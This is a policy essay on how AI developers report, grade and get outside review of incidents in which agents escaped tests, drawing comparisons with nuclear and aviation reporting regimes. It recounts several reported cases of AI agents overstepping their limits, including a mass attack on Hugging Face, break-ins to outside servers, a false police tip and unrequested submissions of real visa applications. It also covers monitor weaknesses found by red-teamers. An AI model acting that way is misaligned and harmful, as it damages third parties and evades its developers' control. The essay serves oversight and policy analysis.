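The terms have nevertheless improved. In June, METR (2026) needed OpenAI's communications and legal team to review and approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Five months later, Apollo's agreement limited the grounds for redaction and allowed Apollo to explain what was missing.

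### Government reviewers and the White House accord

The UK AI Security Institute gets first-hand information when it runs its own tests, and it did not need Anthropic to tell it what Mythos 5 had done in the July test. But the institute had set up that test, so it was partly reviewing its own work when it reviewed the episode.

The institute also depends on developers' cooperation, whereas a nuclear operator cannot exclude its regulator from a new reactor. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model for testing.

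The AI Office comes closest to a nuclear regulator because it can use its powers without a company's consent. It also decides which events to pursue. Its information requests this year could therefore become a real check on what developers say. But so far the office has not published a finding that a company graded an incident wrongly, and the AI Act does not require it to investigate every serious incident.

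The newest arrangement comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, in which companies voluntarily committed to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

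Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before the standards are set. It is also unclear whether the auditors will look at individual incidents. An auditor could confirm that a company has a procedure for grading incidents without re-grading any of them.

The deadline may change little at some companies. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and he finds this plausible. The deadline could matter more for Google and Meta because their break-ins have received much less outside scrutiny.

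### What outside reviewers have found

No reviewer with inside access appears to have publicly concluded that a developer graded an incident too low. METR had planned to investigate Anthropic's break-ins but does not appear to have published a review of them. METR's listed updates up to 5 November include several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which assess dangers more generally.

Reviewers have found other things that developers missed. In a project published in March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which METR published in October, also found new weaknesses. These findings are about how well a company can notice incidents rather than how it grades them.

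METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, provides a larger set of cases. The Decoder reports that it documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. METR aimed to assess the risk of agents acting on their own inside those companies, not to check the severity each company had assigned.

The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) presented METR's count as showing that the attack involved 700 agents, not the one or two people had believed. This does not prove that OpenAI had missed the scale. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* was released alongside METR's report and acknowledges that the outside assessment informed its analysis. Outsiders cannot tell from this who established the number first.

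The lack of published disagreement is weak evidence that the grades were right, because nobody has had both the job of checking them and the freedom to publish all the evidence.

### The case for required investigations

GovAI argues that governments should require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The voluntary investigation of Hugging Face produced concrete lessons, but its limited scope left important questions unanswered. The EU's rules don't require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

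GovAI also wants rules on which data developers must preserve, plans for fixing the failures, and checks that companies have carried out those plans. The data matter most for confirmation, because a reviewer who arrives late cannot recover deleted logs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, say that an investigator needs logs of the agent's activity, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the tools the agent used. They recommend that developers keep this material and provide it on request. Public databases usually lack the most sensitive parts, such as an agent's written reasoning.

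Under such a rule, OpenAI could still have locked away the research model behind most of the breach, which may have been a sensible precaution. But it would have had to keep the model in a form an authorised investigator could test.

The phrase "sufficiently serious" is the weak point because, if the developer decides which incidents qualify, the requirement depends on the same self-rating that the investigation should check. In Britain, the National Officer can open a review without waiting for the operator to admit that its rating is doubtful. An AI investigator would need the same freedom, and enough information about minor events to choose which ones to review.

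### Objections to outside review

The most common objection is that transcripts can show competitors how a company trains its models. Nuclear companies have trade secrets too, and they can ask the NRC to withhold proprietary information from the public, but NRC staff still read it and decide whether the request is justified. AI evaluators often see the sensitive material as well. The main difference is that the AI company under review usually decides what to redact. A neutral official could make that decision instead.

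The security objection is harder to answer. Each outsider with access to a company's systems gives attackers another way in, and evaluators are targets themselves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. Nuclear regulators deal with this risk partly by inspecting on site and keeping security details out of public reports. OpenAI's assessors will likewise work in a secure environment on its premises. Nuclear practice doesn't fully answer the objection, though, because a thief can copy a model but not a reactor.

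There are also few qualified reviewers. METR appears in three of the arrangements in the table, and the Hugging Face review alone occupied three of its investigators for six days and used about $400,000 of free computing. Newer organisations may help. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes one, AVERI, an auditing body that launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and has defined four levels of assurance for AI audits.

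Britain's National Officer checks a sample of nuclear event ratings, which offers a partial model for confirming AI developers' ratings. The Office for Nuclear Regulation also wants a regular workshop, preferably every year, where the people who rate events can train and share experience. Checking a sample of AI incidents would take less work than reviewing them all, but the reviewer would need to choose the sample. An AI reviewer's knowledge may also be out of date within months, whereas nuclear inspectors can spend years learning plants that change slowly.

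The last objection is that reviewers depend on the companies they review. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. METR does accept access and free computing, and it lists its evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. Several of its evaluations with no company involvement were of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. A reviewer who refused a company's terms for a closed model would usually have nothing to review.

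In nuclear practice, the law protects the regulator's independence by giving it access to plants and most of its income. The NRC also limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant, so that inspectors do not become too close to its staff. An AI law could copy all three measures, but they would not have prevented the mistake at Philippsburg, where an independent regulator adopted the operator's reasoning. A reviewer could reduce that risk by writing down its own rating, and the test it used, before reading the company's rating.

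## Mandatory floors on reporting and rating

A reviewer can only check the grade of an event that somebody has reported, and AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to report. A mandatory floor on reporting takes away part of that decision by requiring a company to tell an authority about certain events, however minor the company thinks they are. A floor on rating sets a minimum grade for certain events.

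A company subject only to a reporting floor can still call an event trivial, but an official will see that rating and can question it. With only a rating floor, the company would have to rate the event high enough but might never report it. Reporting floors are also quicker to introduce, because a rating floor needs an agreed scale, which AI doesn't have.

INES sets some minimum ratings, such as level 4 for an event that causes a death from radiation, but use of the scale is voluntary. The binding floors in nuclear power come from treaties and national laws, which apply whether or not anyone has given the event an INES rating.

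### The Convention on Early Notification

The Soviet Union told no other country about the Chernobyl accident for two days. On 28 April 1986, radiation alarms went off at Sweden's Forsmark plant, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and Swedish officials demanded an explanation from Moscow. The IAEA's member states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and it came into force a month later.

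The convention covers reactors, fuel plants, waste sites and many uses of radioactive material. A state has to notify others if an accident meets all of these conditions:

- Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape.
- The material has crossed an international border or may cross one.
- The release "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

The state must then "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any country that may be physically affected what happened, when and where. It must also share what it knows about the cause, the amount and composition of the release, and the weather, along with radiation measurements and the steps it is taking to protect people. It must update this information until the emergency ends. It can report an assumed cause, so it cannot withhold notification because its investigation is unfinished.

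The third condition is the weak point because the convention gives no dose or quantity that would make a release significant, so the state where the accident happened decides for itself. That state has the most to lose from notifying others and, at first, holds most of the evidence. The convention requires notification "forthwith" but sets no limit in hours. It also sets no penalties, and a state could opt out of its dispute-settlement procedures when it joined.

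The convention's threshold is also high. An accident like the one at Goiânia, which killed four people inside one country, would not meet it, and neither would near misses like those at Forsmark and Shika. The current AI laws also set high thresholds.

In 1987 the European Community adopted a rule that requires a member state to notify the others when it decides to take widespread measures to protect the public after a radiological accident. This trigger is firmer than one that depends on whether a release is significant, a judgment a government could dispute, because a government can hardly deny that it has ordered an evacuation.

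### What American nuclear plants must report

National laws require reports of much less serious events. In the United States, the federal regulation 10 CFR 50.72 lists conditions that a nuclear power plant must report to the NRC and sets a deadline in hours for each. The NRC set the current deadlines in 2000.

| Deadline | Examples of what the plant must report |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The plant declares an emergency, or departs from its licence conditions to protect the public |
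| 4 hours | The plant begins a shutdown that its operating limits require, or plans a news release about a safety event |
| 8 hours | A main safety barrier is seriously degraded, a fault could have prevented the removal of heat, or the plant loses much of its ability to assess an emergency |

A companion regulation, 10 CFR 50.73, requires a written report within 60 days of discovering certain events, even if a minor component started the event. The report must give the cause, the other systems that could have done the same job, earlier similar events and the planned corrections. It must also explain how staff discovered each failure, which the OECD's form for AI incidents does not request.

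Many of these conditions involve no harm. A plant has to report that a safety system could not have worked, even if nobody needed it at the time, and any operation outside its licence limits. At Philippsburg, a rule like this would have made the low boron reportable as soon as staff compared the tanks with the operating manual. The argument about whether the reactor was safe anyway could have come later.

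Both regulations generally cover only events discovered within three years of happening. The chain reaction at Shika was hidden for more than seven years, so a company in the same position in America could have argued that neither regulation applied.

The American rules also contain a rating floor, separate from INES. Plants use four emergency classes, and each plant's emergency plan lists the instrument readings and failures that require it to declare at least a given class. Staff must be able to classify an emergency within 15 minutes of the indications appearing. For example, losing all alternating-current power for more than 15 minutes normally requires the second-highest class. Staff can choose a higher class if they think the situation is worse, but they cannot use an expectation that power will return to justify a lower one.

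Fukushima provides the best comparison between a mandatory reporting floor and a rating that depends on judgement. A 1999 Japanese law required operators to notify the authorities of listed conditions, including the loss of all alternating-current power. TEPCO reported that loss at 15:42 on 11 March, within minutes of the flood. At 16:45 it reported that it could no longer confirm the emergency water supply to two reactors. The INES rating took another 32 days to reach the right level, because somebody had to judge how much radioactive material had escaped.

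### Why factual triggers leave less room for judgement

When harm triggers reporting, a developer has to answer several debatable questions before it knows whether to report, as in the hypothetical case of the Belgian hospital.

If the law had required a report within 72 hours of discovering that an agent had entered an outside system without permission, the report would have been due on day 12, because the engineer recognised the hospital's address on day 9. The hospital did not mention the patient until day 14, so the company would have reported before it knew that anybody had died, and its opinion about the cause would not have mattered.

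Officials can also enforce a factual trigger more easily, because they can compare the logs with the date of the report. To dispute a company's view of "materially increased catastrophic risk", they have to show that the company's estimate was unreasonable.

Factual triggers still require some judgement. The American nuclear rules include phrases such as "seriously degraded", and the NRC publishes long guidance with examples so that plants apply them consistently. The rules work partly because every plant has written operating limits, so staff can see when they have broken one. An AI developer may have no equivalent document. "Without permission" is a clear test only if somebody wrote down, before the agent started, which systems it was allowed to use.

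### Testing three triggers on the cases of 2026

The following count is the author's own and applies three possible triggers to eight cases, six compared in the section on how developers graded their incidents and two that Anthropic disclosed in October. In one October case, a model sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. In the other, as Hoefer describes it, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them.

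The first trigger is a model reaching an outside system without permission. The narrow version requires the model to get past an access control, while the broad version only requires it to use an outside system beyond its assigned task. Another trigger is a third party reporting the event before the developer does.

| Case | Got past an access control | Used an outside system beyond its task | Third party reported it first |
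|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| German wiki | No sign of it | Probably | Unclear |
| RubyGems | Disputed | Unclear | Yes |
| Medicare portal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's four break-ins | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Visa applications | No, the form was public | Yes | No |
| Philadelphia police tip | No sign of it | Yes | No |
| **Cases caught** | **4 of 8** | **7 of 8** | **2 of 8** |

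The third-party trigger covers five of the eight cases when combined with the narrow version, and all eight when combined with the broad version. By comparison, Fischer and Presta find that no breakout has clearly met the definition in the American state laws.

The remaining trigger is the discovery that monitoring was off, and on the public evidence none of the eight meets it. This may reflect what companies publish rather than how well their monitors worked. OpenAI has acknowledged running the Hugging Face tests with reduced safeguards, and staff saw an alert on 27 June, but neither fact means that monitoring was off.

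The failure of a barrier meant to keep agents inside a test would have been a better trigger. OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet in late May, so the company would have had to report then, about six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. No other trigger considered here would have required a report before the damage in any of the eight cases. Anthropic would also have had to report its misconfigured tests, but it found the fault only after its models had broken into outside systems.

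The third-party trigger catches few cases, but it would have helped in the disputed RubyGems case. OpenAI would have had to give an authority its account, and officials could have asked for the logs. The trigger works only if the third party can tell whose agent was involved, and GovAI recommends more reliable attribution of agents, among other changes.

Even when a reporting rule catches a case, the report may come late. With a 72-hour deadline, the Australian government would have learned of the Medicare breach in three days instead of a month. The deadline would have made little difference for events that Anthropic itself was slow to notice, such as the Philadelphia tip and the break-in of January 2026.

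The count makes the triggers look better than they are, because all eight cases became public and anyone who writes a trigger after reading about them can make it fit. A fairer test would apply the same wording to events from 2027 or to a developer's unpublished records.

### A rating floor for AI

A rating floor could narrow the disagreements that remain after an incident is reported. In the earlier illustration, the Hugging Face breach could be rated anywhere from level 1 to level 3. If the scale set a minimum of level 2 whenever an agent runs code on an outsider's server without permission, the breach could not be rated level 1.

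The same rule would affect some of the cases Anthropic called "significantly less severe" in October, because one category of those cases involved exploiting a flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic could still argue that these events were milder than its earlier break-ins, but it could not rate them at level 1.

Mandatory floors make ratings somewhat less accurate. An incident in which an agent ran one harmless command would receive the same minimum rating as one in which an agent copied a customer database. This matters less near the bottom of the scale, where a level is mainly meant to make somebody look at the event. Setting floors at the highest levels would be a mistake until there is more agreement about what belongs there.

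### Proposals to widen the duty

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Such a rule would have made most of the eight cases easier to classify, because several began in tests, which the EU's rules may not cover.

Congress could also set up a reporting regime, as Thallam (2026) suggests in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*. Thallam attributes the recent failures to faulty testing environments that cybersecurity standards several years old could have prevented, not to models outsmarting the people overseeing them. If so, requiring a report whenever a barrier fails would suit the problem well. But Anthropic had to withdraw a similar explanation for its own break-ins, so a report should describe both the barrier that failed and what the model did after getting past it.

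### What the US government has asked for

In early September the Trump administration's framework for advanced AI had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but a month later the White House was demanding reports.

The change followed Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported, on 9 October, that the Super Intelligence Force, the president's AI task force, wanted companies to disclose incidents. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the instruction requires companies to report and immediately remedy any rogue behaviour by their products.

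The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but named no penalties or means of enforcement in its statement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The demand therefore has no clear legal force, despite its very broad trigger. Its deadline, "immediately", is also no more precise than "forthwith" in the 1986 convention.

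The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, but Michael has threatened to use export controls against AI companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

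On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of AI agents. The guidance is voluntary. It is the government's most detailed on securing AI test environments, according to Johnson (2026) in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

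The definitions in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) would make a good starting point for a law. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The event counts whether it happens in development, testing or use, even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. OpenAI's observations in May would fit one of these definitions.

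The definition excludes attacks in which someone else directs the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page it reads. It also depends on the word "significant", which the developer interprets. The agencies advise each company to set its own severity scores, and they list incident severity scores among the areas for future work. The document therefore sets no binding floor on reporting and no floor on rating. But it recommends that companies open a channel for reports from affected outsiders, which would make a third-party trigger easier to apply.

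Later measures have not changed the legal position. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published on 2 November, covers a May workshop on AI incidents and lists the sharing of incident information as future work. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks on them, according to a Reuters story carried in EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

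The task force then recommended at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that voluntarily report incidents in good faith. Accounts differ on who would benefit. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a think tank's newsletter, describes relief for companies affected by AI-driven attacks. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) describes leniency for AI companies whose own models carry out attacks. The first account fits the 12 November agenda better.

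| Federal measure | What it covers | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 29 September | Internal controls and outside audits | No; Trump called it "morally binding" |
| Task force demand, 9 October | Immediate disclosure and remedy of incidents | It claims to, but cites no penalty |
| Reporting system under Michael | Early warnings of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | No rule came with the assignment |
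| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, 16 October | Incidents and near misses in training and testing | No |
| Justice Department guidance, 3 December | Compliance with existing law when using AI | It creates no new duty |

According to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, the Justice Department's guidance warns that prosecutors will pursue AI-related misconduct but rules out creating a new legal regime. Fischer and Presta note that the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to establish when an agent acted by itself. They also note that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. The binding duties in the United States currently come from the states.

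### Too many reports

A badly worded reporting trigger could overwhelm an authority with reports. Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts and found four break-ins, so a rule that made every sign of internet access reportable would have produced about 2.3 million reports for each break-in. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of alerts already burden the people who check them inside companies.

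The triggers tested above are much narrower because they require an agent to exceed its permissions or a barrier to fail. A law would still have to define what counts as a single event. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether repeats of the same failure should count as one incident or many. The visa case could produce one report or 20, and the Hugging Face breach could produce one or several hundred. Counting all occurrences with the same cause in the same test as one event would keep the number of reports manageable.

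When the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, rewrote its rules on written reports in 1983, it stopped requiring reports of many events that had proved individually unimportant and asked for fuller analysis of the rest. Plants generally don't have to report the failure of one component if a backup in the same system could have done the job. They can also withdraw a telephone report if later analysis shows that the event did not qualify. In 2018 the industry's trade association asked the NRC to drop telephone reports for all non-emergency events, arguing that resident inspectors already hear about them. An AI authority has no resident inspectors, so the same argument would not help AI developers.

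### Rules that age

AI changes much faster than nuclear plants, so a list of reportable facts could soon be out of date. This is a bigger danger for triggers that mention a particular technique or the amount of computation used in training than for triggers that describe what happened to somebody else. For example, "An agent ran code on a computer it had no permission to use" would have made sense in 2023 and should still make sense after the models change.

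The American nuclear rules have lasted partly because they refer to each plant's own licence limits, so the federal rule can stay the same when a plant changes. An AI law could similarly require developers to record in advance which systems each agent may use and to report departures from that record. The three agencies already recommend clear task limits and, where possible, a strict list of approved network connections. A developer could defeat the rule by writing very broad permissions, so an authority would need to see the records.

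OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for establishing agreed safeguards now and strengthening them as capabilities evolve. To allow for such changes, a law could set a date for reviewing its list of triggers, and officials could use the reports they have received to decide what to add or remove.

### Looking less in order to find less

A reporting duty that begins when a company discovers an incident gives the company a reason not to look for incidents. If Anthropic had not searched its records after OpenAI's announcement, it would have had no break-ins to announce in July and would have avoided months of criticism. A strict reporting rule could make the next company less willing to search. This objection is more serious than the other two because wording the trigger better does not solve it.

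Nuclear law reduces the problem by requiring operators to look for faults. A plant's licence sets out how often staff must test safety equipment, so they are likely to find a failed backup generator at the next test, whether or not the company wants to know. Operators must also report losing the instruments they need to assess an emergency.

Both ideas could apply to AI. Requiring companies to report monitoring failures would make it risky to switch monitors off or let them lapse, which is a reason to keep that trigger even though it caught none of the 2026 cases. Under the third-party trigger, a company that ignored its own logs would have to explain why an outsider found the event first.

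These triggers still depend on a minimum standard for monitoring. Without one, a developer that had no monitors could report nothing, because it would have no monitor failures to report. A law could require developers to keep records of every test in which agents might reach outside systems, and to search those records at set intervals using a method an authority has approved. It could also penalise a missed search more heavily than a late discovery, so that a company that searched and found an old incident would be better off than one that had not searched.

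## Confidential channels for reporting

A company that searches its records and finds an old incident risks lawsuits, penalties and bad publicity. A confidential channel lowers the risk by keeping the report from the public or by protecting the person who files it. Nuclear power and aviation have used such channels for decades, in quite different ways, and AI companies now have a few.

### The nuclear system that the public cannot read

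INES gives the public a level and a short description. An engineer at another plant needs to know which part failed, why, and whether their own plant uses the same part. The IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) run a separate system for this purpose, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS), which is older than INES. The NEA began a trial in 1980, and the IAEA opened the system to its own members with nuclear power in 1983.

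Participation in the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System is voluntary. Each country appoints a coordinator, who decides which events would interest other countries. For urgent events, the coordinator can send a short report within a month. The main report covers the event's causes, its importance for safety, corrective actions and lessons. Only users with a password can read it. NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020), a public digest of the reports, explains that restricting access encourages openness within the nuclear community.

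IRS reports identify the plant where an event happened. The original guidelines, in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Operation of a Nuclear Power Plant Incident Reporting System*, ask for the plant's name, its licensee and how staff detected the incident. Reports are "Restricted" by default, which lets a national authority pass them on for official purposes. A country can also ask for a report to be "Confidential", so that only listed recipients may see it. Limiting who can read the reports protects candour, and those readers can still ask the plant questions.

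The guidelines cover events close to near misses as well as actual harm. They also provide a mild check on countries failing to report, by letting the NEA's staff ask a country about an incident that they have heard of elsewhere and that seems to meet the criteria.

The system held more than 4,300 reports by 2020, but countries use it sparingly. They filed 231 reports in 1985 and 77 in 2018. From 2015 to 2017 they filed 246, or a little over two a year for each of the 35 countries then taking part. The NRC points out that national systems collect far more events because they have lower reporting thresholds.

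The decline in reports doesn't show that plants became safer or that coordinators became less candid, and the two agencies warn against using the counts to measure safety. NEA's *Update on the Use of International Operating Experience Feedback* (2015), which reprints the findings of a 2006 review, provides better evidence of uneven reporting. The review found that some countries reported only highly significant events, while others included lesser ones. Reports often lacked follow-up on corrective actions, and nobody recorded whether similar plants had made the same repairs. A textbook chapter, GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety*, adds that countries' contributions were often out of proportion to the number of plants they operated.

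Pooling reports still reveals patterns that a single plant would miss. Human performance played a part in 153 of the 246 events. Some events closely resembled ones from earlier years, so the NEA and IAEA suspected that plants had not always acted effectively on the earlier lessons.

### The exchange among nuclear operators

Nuclear operators also report to one another. After Chernobyl, they concluded that an accident at one plant affected them all, and in May 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). It now has more than 125 members, which run over 460 reactors.

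Members send WANO reports of their events, and WANO circulates monthly summaries. When an event makes the news, WANO also sends a short notice to members' chief executives, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). WANO posts its analyses and its figures for how many events members report on a website for members, according to its *Year-End Highlights Report 2021* (2021). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether operators report more to WANO than to their regulators.

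WANO goes further than the IRS in checking that members act on what they read. It issues recommendations for the most important events and trends, and Dixon's *New Significant Operating Experience Report Workshops in Paris* describes carrying them out as part of membership. Teams from other operators visit each plant and judge how well it has followed the recommendations, but the public doesn't learn which plants did badly.

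The two nuclear systems don't share everything. The 2006 review found that proprietary restrictions kept some databases from exchanging information, especially with WANO. Neither system learned of the 1999 chain reaction at Shika while the company was hiding it. Limiting who can read reports helps operators that are willing to talk to their peers, but it does little to uncover an event that an operator has decided to hide from everyone.

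### Aviation's neutral receiver

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in the United States is designed for individuals. It followed a crash in December 1974, when an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

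The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to a regulator that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA cannot punish pilots, and it understands aircraft well enough to analyse their reports.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports. The form has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter with questions before they stamp the strip with the date and send it back as proof of filing. They remove other identifying details before adding the report to a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

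The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who filed them. It can still investigate a violation using evidence from elsewhere, and it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will waive a fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the past five years.
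- The pilot filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

Reports about accidents and crimes get no confidentiality. NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached.

| | IRS | WANO | ASRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | A national coordinator | Nuclear operators | Individual aviation workers |
| Who reads the reports | Registered experts and officials | Members | Anyone, once NASA has removed identifying details |
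| Is the source named? | Yes | Yes, at least when an event is already in the news | No |
| What encourages candour | Restricted access | Restricted access and shared interest | Anonymity, a neutral receiver and limited immunity |

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) protects reporters most fully and also has the most open database. NASA can publish the accounts because it removes names from them. The International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS), which covers nuclear plants, keeps the names and restricts access to the accounts.

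### Why the counts do not measure risk

The number of ASRS reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report:

reports = events × reporting rate

Suppose 1,000 pilots stray from their assigned altitude in a year and 20% report it, which gives 200 reports. If 300 reports arrive the next year, the number of events may have risen to 1,500, or the reporting rate may have risen to 30%. The reports alone cannot show which, but if they are truthful and each describes a separate event, at least 300 events took place.

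For this reason NASA warns that its reports can't be used to estimate how often events occur or whether they are becoming more common. Kumar and colleagues apply the same caution to their registry of AI agent incidents. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the share to 40%, so the figure depends heavily on who published.

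A legal duty to report doesn't fully solve underreporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of low compliance even where reporting is mandatory, as with bad reactions to vaccines. It suggests that reporting works better when the reporter also gains from fixing the problem, or when the law adds an incentive such as a safe harbour.

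### From an AI company to a regulator

California's SB 53 requires AI developers to file incident reports and assessments of the risks from models they use internally, and exempts both from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may pass the reports to the governor, the legislature, federal agencies and other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, it must also publish an annual summary with the details anonymised and combined.

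The first summary may contain very little, because no breakout in 2026 clearly met the state's definition of a critical safety incident. An empty summary would give a misleading impression of the year. The law doesn't require the office to send developers a fuller version to learn from.

The EU's AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive, but does not require them to publish serious incident reports. The public therefore had to learn from a Commission spokesperson that OpenAI had filed no report on RubyGems.

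Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system closer to the IRS. Developers' reports could stay confidential within government, but an agency could share anonymised findings with other companies if it thought they would benefit. They also want reports to reach officials with relevant expertise, such as a health regulator for a report about a hospital.

### Between AI companies

The nearest AI equivalent to WANO is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four developers founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that all its members, by then six American companies, had signed an agreement to share information about ways to defeat a model's safeguards, attacks on models, and dangerous abilities that a company discovers in a model.

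An agent's escape from a test could fall under the agreement, since it reveals both a weakness and an ability. But the public cannot see what members have told one another. The forum also has no counterpart to WANO's peer reviews, in which other operators visit a plant to check that it has acted on earlier lessons.

The events of 2026 suggest that private sharing did not work quickly enough. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's public announcement in July. If OpenAI had privately warned its competitors in May, when its staff first saw agents reaching the internet, Anthropic could have started looking about eight weeks earlier. OpenAI may have sent such a warning, but neither company has mentioned one, and Anthropic says the public announcement prompted its search.

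AI companies have reasons to hesitate before warning each other about incidents. A detailed warning can reveal to rivals how a company trains its models, and competition law limits what competitors may discuss. Sharing was easier for nuclear operators in one respect, because many of them sell electricity in different regions and lose nothing when a distant plant runs better.

### From an employee to an outsider

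An employee may know about an event that the company has graded too low or has not reported. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for disclosing such information, or from using contracts to prevent the disclosure. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk.

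The employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. The section may also not cover an engineer who works on other things and happens to see an alarming log, although California's general whistleblower law could still protect them.

Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and pass reports to the company's officers and directors at least every quarter. Under OpenAI's voluntary framework, an employee can flag a case and appeal to senior leadership. The mandatory channel improves on this because the directors hear of the concern even if a manager dismisses it.

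European law protects more people. As Bommasani and colleagues note, the AI Act builds on the EU's Whistleblower Directive. The directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and lets them go straight to an authority. It also protects public disclosure in some circumstances, such as when the authority has failed to act. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online tool that accepts anonymous reports. A researcher in San Francisco could use the tool but probably could not rely on European law to contest being fired there.

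Both systems are poorly suited to near misses. An OpenAI employee who saw the agents' messages in May would have struggled to show that the company had broken a law, because no law clearly required a report. The employee would have had to argue that the messages revealed a specific and substantial danger. Bommasani and colleagues suggest protecting a wider range of good-faith reports, because conduct can be risky without being illegal.

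Outside researchers need protection too. Bommasani and colleagues report that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks losing access or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection. Outsiders discovered the RubyGems activity, so discouraging them makes it easier for a company to leave an incident unreported.

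### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

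The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the way the company communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

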